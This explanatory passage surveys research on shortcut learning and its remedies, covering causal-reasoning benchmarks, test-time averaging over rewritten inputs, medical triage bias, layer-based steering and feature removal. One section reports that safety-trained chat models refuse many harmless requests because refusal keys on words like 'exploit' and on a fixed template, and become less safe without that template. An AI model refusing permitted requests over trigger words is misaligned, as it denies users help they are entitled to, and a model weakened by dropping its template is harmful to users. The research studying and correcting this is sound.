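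Gui and Ji trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on PrOntoQA, a benchmark for logical deduction, and CLadder, a benchmark for formal reasoning about cause and effect. Each has an ordinary test set, an "anti-sense" set with swapped or unlikely events, and a "non-sense" set with random strings for names. The table shows accuracy after training on examples that included written reasoning. GPT-4o also reasoned step by step but did not receive this training.

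| Training | PrOntoQA: ordinary / anti-sense / non-sense (%) | CLadder: ordinary / anti-sense / non-sense (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86.5 / 80.3 / 80.5 | 70.0 / 71.2 / 72.4 |
| 100 examples, original words | 99.5 / 70.8 / 79.0 | 68.0 / 68.9 / 62.7 |
| 100 examples, letters | 87.5 / 82.5 / 81.0 | 76.0 / 78.0 / 69.4 |
| 200 examples, original words | 100 / 75.0 / 80.3 | 68.7 / 68.9 / 66.1 |
| 200 examples, letters | 95.0 / 88.5 / 92.0 | 79.0 / 79.9 / 73.7 |
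| 90% of the data, original words | 100 / 74.0 / 83.8 | 95.4 / 95.7 / 88.1 |
| 90% of the data, letters | 99.5 / 93.0 / 96.8 | 93.1 / 94.6 / 88.6 |

On PrOntoQA, more training data with the original words hardly helped on the anti-sense questions, while replacing those words with letters raised accuracy from 74% to 93%. On CLadder, letters helped when examples were scarce but made little difference with the full data. Models trained on CLadder's original words already did about equally well on its ordinary and anti-sense sets, so there was less of a shortcut to remove.

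Gui and Ji report that the conversion lowers performance on ordinary questions by less than 3%. But their results show a 12-point drop on PrOntoQA with 100 examples, perhaps because familiar words had helped the model there.

Hiding familiar words from a model that has not been trained to rely on causal features can make it less accurate. *Caliper* (2026) anonymised the names in CLadder questions for five such open models. Accuracy on questions about interventions fell in all five, by 7.6 points on average, to between 51% and 59%. The models may have owed much of their modest success on those questions to familiar words.

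The method suits tasks where only the form matters. It would be useless for the car-wash question, because a reader who sees only letters cannot know that the car has to be at the car wash.

### Safety training that relies on trigger words

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. The causal cue for refusal is the user's intent, but many harmful requests contain words such as "exploit", and requests in the training data usually follow a fixed template of role markers. In *DeShortcut-Align*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that models learn to use both the words and the template as shortcuts to refusal. During reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for good responses, one model learned to depend on the template within about 40 steps and then increasingly on the words. After about 100 steps, the rewards were close to their maximum and little training signal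 remained, much as in gradient starvation.

The remedy has three stages. A program first masks each word of a harmful request in turn and measures how much the probability of the refusal changes. GPT-4o then writes harmless requests containing the most influential words, such as questions about defending a system, and another model writes helpful answers for training. The final stage trains the model with its attention to the template blocked and rewards it for giving the same safe response as before.

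The table compares ordinary reinforcement learning with the full remedy. The harmless requests come from tests of excessive refusal.

| Model | Training | Harmful requests resisted, with template (%) | Without template (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) | Reasoning and coding score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7B | ordinary | 99.9 | 93.4 | 74.3 | 63.9 |
| | remedy | 97.1 | 93.4 | 31.0 | 65.8 |
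| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 14B | ordinary | 99.5 | 87.9 | 42.3 | 73.9 |
| | remedy | 95.0 | 91.3 | 20.3 | 76.6 |
| Qwen3, 4B | ordinary | 99.6 | 86.1 | 34.0 | 77.7 |
| | remedy | 98.3 | 92.9 | 18.7 | 78.5 |

The remedy roughly halved refusals of harmless requests, though the 7B model had refused only 1.7% of them before any safety training. The evidence on templates is more mixed. Liu and colleagues report that after the remedy, removing the template reduced safety by less in every model. For the 7B model, this was entirely because it scored lower with the template. The other two models did become safer when used without it.

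Removing one shortcut could strengthen the other. When the researchers trained the 7B model with the harmless requests and skipped the template stage, it refused only 28.7% of harmless requests, but the drop in safety without the template grew from 6.5 to 12.9 points. When they used only the template stage, the drop fell to 2.6 points, but the model still refused 70% of harmless requests.

Adding harmless requests mattered more than choosing which words to build them around. In a comparison using supervised training, requests built around randomly chosen words cut refusals from 48.7% to 35.3%, and requests built around the most influential words cut them to 28.0%. However, the random words reduced safety more.

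### What someone has to know first

Gui and Ji cite an earlier proof that no method can learn to generalise out of distribution without some outside information. If a shortcut and a causal cue fit the training labels equally well, nothing in the training examples shows which one is causal. Every method in this section therefore relies on such outside information.

| Method | What it needs |
|---|---|
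| Matching sentences | A list of words that people have labelled as genuine or spurious |
| UNMASK | Shortcuts that a line of code can detect, and an editor that can remove them without changing the label |
| Counterfactual invariance | The shortcut's value in each example, and whether text or label came first |
| Invariant risk minimisation | Several datasets in which the shortcut's correlation differs |
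| Causally contrastive learning | A classifier that is not already too biased to judge the substitutes |
| Replacing events with letters | Certainty that the identity of the events never affects the answer |
| DeShortcut-Align | The template's location, and a writer that can tell harmless requests from harmful ones |

### When the prompt brings the shortcut back

A model that has learned to use causal evidence may still not use it when the prompt also contains the shortcut. Xun (2026) studied this in *Evidence-Type Competition* using *Simpson's paradox*, in which a correlation in the data is the reverse of the true effect. For example, patients who take a helpful drug may die more often than others because doctors give it to the sickest.

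Xun generated artificial worlds of numerical variables and trained small networks (26 million parameters) to answer questions about them. Each prompt gave a few records from a world and asked what Y would be if someone set X to a certain value. *Observational* records listed the variables as they happened to occur, and *interventional* records listed them after someone had set X. In all 50 test worlds, X and Y were negatively correlated, but raising X raised Y.

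| Records in the prompts | Right direction | No clear direction | Wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observational only | 7 | 14 | 29 |
| Both kinds | 18 | 13 | 19 |
| Interventional only | 41 | 5 | 4 |

Each row describes a separately trained network, so the differences could come from what each network had learned. To test this, Xun took the network trained on both kinds of record and changed only its prompts. With four interventional records and one observational record, it gave the right direction in 31 of 37 worlds and the wrong one in 1. With four of each, it was right in 17 and wrong in 11. In a related test, replacing the numbers in the observational records with zeros raised the correct answers from 16 to 25 out of 33. The network could therefore use either the causal evidence or the correlation with the same weights, depending on what else was in the prompt.

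More causal training data did not solve the problem. Xun raised the share of interventional training examples from zero to 100% while the prompts still contained observational records. The networks predicted larger effects, but the proportion with the right direction stayed between 20% and 50%, with no upward trend. Following the correlation was a reasonable strategy in training because it gave the right direction for most pairs of variables.

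A model trained to avoid a shortcut can pass a test without the shortcut and still fail when a user's prompt contains it. Removing the shortcut from the prompt also helps, as it did when Gui and Ji replaced events with letters, but only if someone knows which part to remove.

The networks had also learned a shortcut. Raising X raised Y in every training world, so a network could do well by always predicting an increase. Xun tested two of the networks on 50 worlds adapted from CLadder. The true effect was negative in 27 of these worlds, and the two networks got the direction wrong in 25 and 24 of those 27. After retraining with effects in both directions, the interventional-only network could identify the direction in worlds like those it had trained on, but the bias towards an increase remained on the CLadder worlds.

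The experiments used lists of numbers and networks with no pre-training on text, so they do not show how often this happens in language models that people use. At 930 million parameters, the network trained on both kinds of record still gave the wrong direction in 14 of 44 worlds, compared with 3 of 50 for the network trained only on interventional records. But the interventional-only network gave no clear direction in 33 worlds, so at that size it had learned much less about the effects.

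## Can a shortcut be removed after training?

Apart from better prompts, all the remedies so far require changing a model's training. Only well-resourced companies can train the most capable models, as Cotta and Maddison (2024) point out in *Test-Time Fairness and Robustness in Large Language Models*. A hospital that pays to use such a model usually can't see its training data or change its parameters, and may have no labelled examples of its own. The hospital can still change what it gives the model and how it uses the answers. The easiest option is to instruct the model to ignore the shortcut, but Cotta and Maddison found that telling a model to be unbiased did not reliably help.

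### Averaging over rewritten inputs

Matton and colleagues propose *counterfactual test-time augmentation*, which puts the same question to the model once for each value of the shortcut. Suppose a user wants to know whether a biography describes an attorney or a paralegal, and the shortcut is gender. A second model, the editor, writes one version about a man and one about a woman and leaves the rest alone. The user then averages the two predictions:

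corrected probability = sum over shortcut values s of w_s × (model's probability for the version with s),

where the weights w_s add up to 1. A biography of a man and an otherwise identical biography of a woman produce the same two versions. If the weights don't depend on the original gender either, the corrected answer can't.

The best weight for each shortcut value is its share of the training examples with the same causal cue, P(S = s | cue). By the law of total probability, the weighted average of the model's predictions is then the probability of the label given the cue alone. In the earlier example, the shortcut appeared in 90% of class 1 examples and 10% of class 0 examples. A reversed cue with log-odds of −1 gives class 1 a probability of 0.27, so the shortcut appeared in 0.27 × 0.9 + 0.73 × 0.1, or about 32%, of training examples with that cue. The model predicts class 1 with probability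 0.77 when the shortcut is present and 0.04 when it is absent. The weighted average is 0.32 × 0.77 + 0.68 × 0.04, or about 0.27, which is the probability given the cue alone.

A user generally can't work out these weights from the predictions, which show how much the shortcut moves the answer but not how common it was in training. Suppose it had instead appeared in 50% of class 1 examples and 1.2% of class 0 examples. A cue with log-odds of −2.5 would then produce the same two predictions, 0.77 and 0.04, but the ideal answer would be 0.08. Unlabelled test texts generally aren't enough to work out the weights either, since the shortcut may occur with different labels than it did in training.

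The simplest alternative is to weight every version equally.

| Log-odds from the cue | Prediction with the shortcut | Prediction without it | Equal-weight average | Ideal answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no cue) | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| −1 (weak reversed cue) | 0.77 | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| −3 (strong reversed cue) | 0.31 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.05 |

The average is on the correct side of 0.5 in both reversed cases, but too close to it. The order of the texts is still correct, because each prediction rises with the log-odds from the cue, so their average does too. Matton and colleagues prove that any fixed weights preserve the ideal ranking if the model has learned its training data perfectly.

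### Choosing the weights

A language model can also estimate the ideal weights, because it assigns a probability to any text by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. Each version's weight is its probability divided by the total for all versions. These weights are ideal if the model's text probabilities match the training data and the versions differ in probability only because of the shortcut. A clumsy edit breaks the second condition by making one version improbable for an unrelated reason.

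Matton and colleagues therefore run three tests on a batch of unlabelled texts and return to equal weights if any of them fails:

1. *Strength.* Changing the shortcut must move the log-odds by at least 0.5 on average. Below that, all weightings give nearly the same answer.
2. *Collapse.* The median weight on any one shortcut value must not exceed 0.8. A higher figure may mean that the editor writes one version more fluently.
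3. *Alignment.* Texts whose content points to a label should put more weight on the shortcut value that went with that label in training. The rank correlation between the two must be at least 0.5.

They fixed these thresholds before running the experiments. Using equal weights unnecessarily should distort only the probabilities, but bad estimates can also distort the ranking.

### How well averaging works

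The experiments used the six models and two tasks described earlier, with the shortcut's correlation reversed at test time. In the mathematics task, a fixed rule swapped the sentence giving the user's opinion. In the biographies, Claude Opus changed the names, pronouns and other signs of gender. The researchers fine-tuned the models either on the answers alone or on the whole text, including the input. The table shows how often the models ranked a pair of examples correctly; guessing would give 0.5.

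| Method | Mathematics, answers only | Biographies, answers only | Mathematics, whole text | Biographies, whole text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.077 | 0.378 | 0.062 | 0.271 |
| Equal weights | 0.676 | 0.945 | 0.700 | 0.913 |
| Weights from text probabilities | 0.654 | 0.814 | 0.745 | 0.930 |
| Weights chosen by the three tests | 0.676 | 0.945 | 0.725 | 0.930 |
| Fine-tuning on balanced data | 0.791 | 0.945 | 0.688 | 0.938 |

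The three tests mostly selected good weights. They always selected equal weights for models trained on the answers alone, which were not trained to model the distribution of inputs. On the biographies, averaging matched balanced fine-tuning without using any labelled data. On mathematics, it beat the balanced models trained on whole texts, but these were a weak baseline, because balanced training on the answers alone reached 0.791.

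The probabilities were less satisfactory. With equal weights, the models trained on answers alone classified only 52% of the mathematical solutions correctly, compared with 72% after balanced training. The task's design probably explains much of this. It used three opinion sentences, and "I'm unsure whether this solution is correct" had followed 47.5% of correct solutions in training but only 2.5% of incorrect ones. Two of the three versions therefore pushed the model towards "correct". By the log-odds formula, the average falls below 0.5 only if the solution itself favours "incorrect" by more than about 6 to 1. A sentence that looks neutral to a person may still shift the model's prediction, which is why Matton and colleagues prefer averaging to replacing the shortcut with a supposedly neutral value.

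Averaging also helped models that had not been fine-tuned for these tasks. Equal weights raised their ranking score from 0.113 to 0.609 on mathematics, where they had mostly agreed with the user's opinion, and from 0.762 to 0.792 on the biographies. Cotta and Maddison's earlier method, *out-of-context prompting*, scored 0.552 on mathematics and 0.777 on the biographies. In that method, the model being tested does the rewriting itself, first hiding the shortcut and then inserting a randomly chosen value.

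The correction lowers scores when the old correlation still holds. On test data that matched the training data, the answer-only models' score fell from 0.964 to 0.676 on mathematics and from 0.992 to 0.945 on the biographies. A user therefore needs a reason to apply the correction, such as expecting the correlation to change or rejecting the shortcut as unfair even where it works.

### Shortcuts that leave traces

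Rewriting requires someone to name the shortcut, list its values and find every trace of it in the text. The last step was easier in the biography test because the researchers kept only the paralegals' biographies that the editor could write convincingly for both genders and with gender removed.

In other texts, deleting the obvious words may not be enough. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) asked five models to rate the urgency of emergency-department cases, each written with a male and a female patient. Removing name, age and gender cut the share of cases in which Gemini-3-Flash's two ratings differed from 11.7% to 0.5%, about what repeating an identical prompt produced. Its agreement with human ratings fell by only 2.3%. DeepSeek-V3.1 had rated the woman as less urgent 2.15 times as often as the man. That ratio fell to 1.00 with all three details removed, but only to 1.25 with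 age left in. Age also affects how urgent a case is, so deleting it can remove part of the causal cue.

### Correcting answers from the model's layers

A user who can inspect a model while it runs has another option, which does not require naming the shortcut. Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, worked with models that read hospital records and answered whether a patient had a given disease. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and a technique called the *logit lens* converts the activity at any layer into scores for possible next words. The score for "Yes" minus the score for "No" is the margin at that layer. The method compares the margin at an early layer, where the model first leans clearly one way, with the margin at the last layer:

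- If both favour the same answer and the margin has grown by more than a set threshold, the method reinforces that answer.
- If both favour "Yes" but the margin has not grown enough, it pushes towards "No".
- In all other cases, including when the two layers disagree, it leaves the answer alone.

The method reads the model's internal states but changes only the final scores for the two answers. At the strength used in the main tests, it shifts the final margin by the size of the early margin. Suppose the margin for "Yes" is 1.2 at the early layer and 1.0 at the last. The margin has not grown, so the method subtracts 1.2, which leaves −0.2 and changes the answer to "No". Reinforcement can fix an error only if the model generated an answer other than the one its layers favoured. Sakib and colleagues report that this was true of most errors in that group.

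On records covering 16 diseases, the method fixed 17.7% of the errors made by Llama 3.1 8B and made 1.3% of its correct answers wrong, a net gain of 201 correct answers. Asking the model to reason step by step fixed 35.7% of the errors but made 47.5% of the correct answers wrong. *FairSteer*, an earlier method that shifts a model's internal activity along a direction learned from paired examples, had a net gain of 19 on a subset where the new method gained 146. The new method needs to select which answers to correct, because applying the correction to every record raised the share of correct "Yes" answers it made wrong from 0.1% to 6.4%.

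The correction had a smaller effect on the shortcut. Changing the patient's gender in the prompt, which was irrelevant to all 16 diseases, altered 25.1% of the answers before the correction and 21.5% after it. The rate for hypertension fell from 53.5% to 38.0%, but the rate for venous insufficiency rose from 30.2% to 33.8%. The correction also spoiled more answers than it fixed for venous insufficiency and four other diseases.

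A model that changes its answer when gender is swapped does not necessarily rely on gender, because other changes of wording can also change its answer. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. When they paraphrased one sentence instead, it changed 14.1%. They did find clear gender bias in classifying occupations from biographies, the kind of text Matton and colleagues used. Sakib and colleagues did not test paraphrases, so some of their 25.1% may be due to the change of wording rather than to gender.

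The method fixed 19.8% of the errors that depended on the stated gender and only 4.9% of the others. A uniform push towards the correct answer fixed both kinds about equally often, so the gender-dependent errors were not just easier to change. The method still needs labelled examples to set the strength of the correction. The strength that worked on the main dataset also worked on a second one, but on a third, about drug use, it broke slightly more answers than it fixed until the researchers doubled it. All the models had 7 or 8 billion parameters.

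### Switching off features inside the model

Researchers with full access to a model can try to remove the shortcut from its internal activity. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) trained a classifier on top of a small language model to tell professors from nurses, using only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted the profession perfectly, a case the log-odds formula excludes. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, networks that break internal activity into features a person can often interpret, and found 67 features that drove the classifier's answers. They judged 55 of these irrelevant to the profession and switched them off. On a set with equal numbers of men and women in each profession, accuracy rose from 61.9% to 88.5%. Further training on the original data raised it to 93.1%. *SAEBench* (2025) made this kind of removal a standard test of sparse autoencoders.

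Some attributes are easier to isolate than others. In *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) could change the gender of the patients a model described by replacing activity in a single middle layer. Race was spread over more of the network, and they could change it only partly.

Methods for finding a feature in a model can also learn a shortcut. A common method subtracts the average activity on examples without a property from the average on examples with it, and treats the result as the direction in which the model represents that property. Karlekar, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Do You CARE to Generalize?*, looked for the direction that separates singular from plural subjects. In their data, 95% of the singular subjects stood alone, as in "The grandfather", and 95% of the plural ones had a clause attached, such as "that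 the father visits". The direction they found in GPT-2 classified 93.3% of similar examples correctly, but only 50.0% when the clause was uninformative and 6.0% when the correlation was reversed, because it had picked up the clause instead of the subject's number. Their remedy learns one direction shared by both sentence types and a separate adjustment for each. The shared direction scored 84.5% on the reversed data in GPT-2 and 68.5% in Gemma-2B, but the method requires the sentence types to be labeled first.

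### A cue the model never learned

Removing a shortcut helps only as far as the model can already use the causal cue. The professor and nurse classifier recovered because its underlying language model had learned about professions before classifier training. The causal cue is harder in the mathematics task. After answer-only training with the 95% version of the opinion sentence, averaging gave a ranking score of 0.676, well below the 0.791 from balanced training. When the sentence marked only 75% of incorrect solutions and 25% of correct ones, averaging gave 0.796 and balanced training 0.790. This is probably because the weaker shortcut left more examples from which the models had to learn the mathematics, as gradient starvation would predict.

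In the extreme case, a model has learned only the shortcut that "ball" signals the club meaning of "bat". Replacing "ball" with other objects and averaging the predictions then gives the same answer whether someone swung the bat or the bat flapped.
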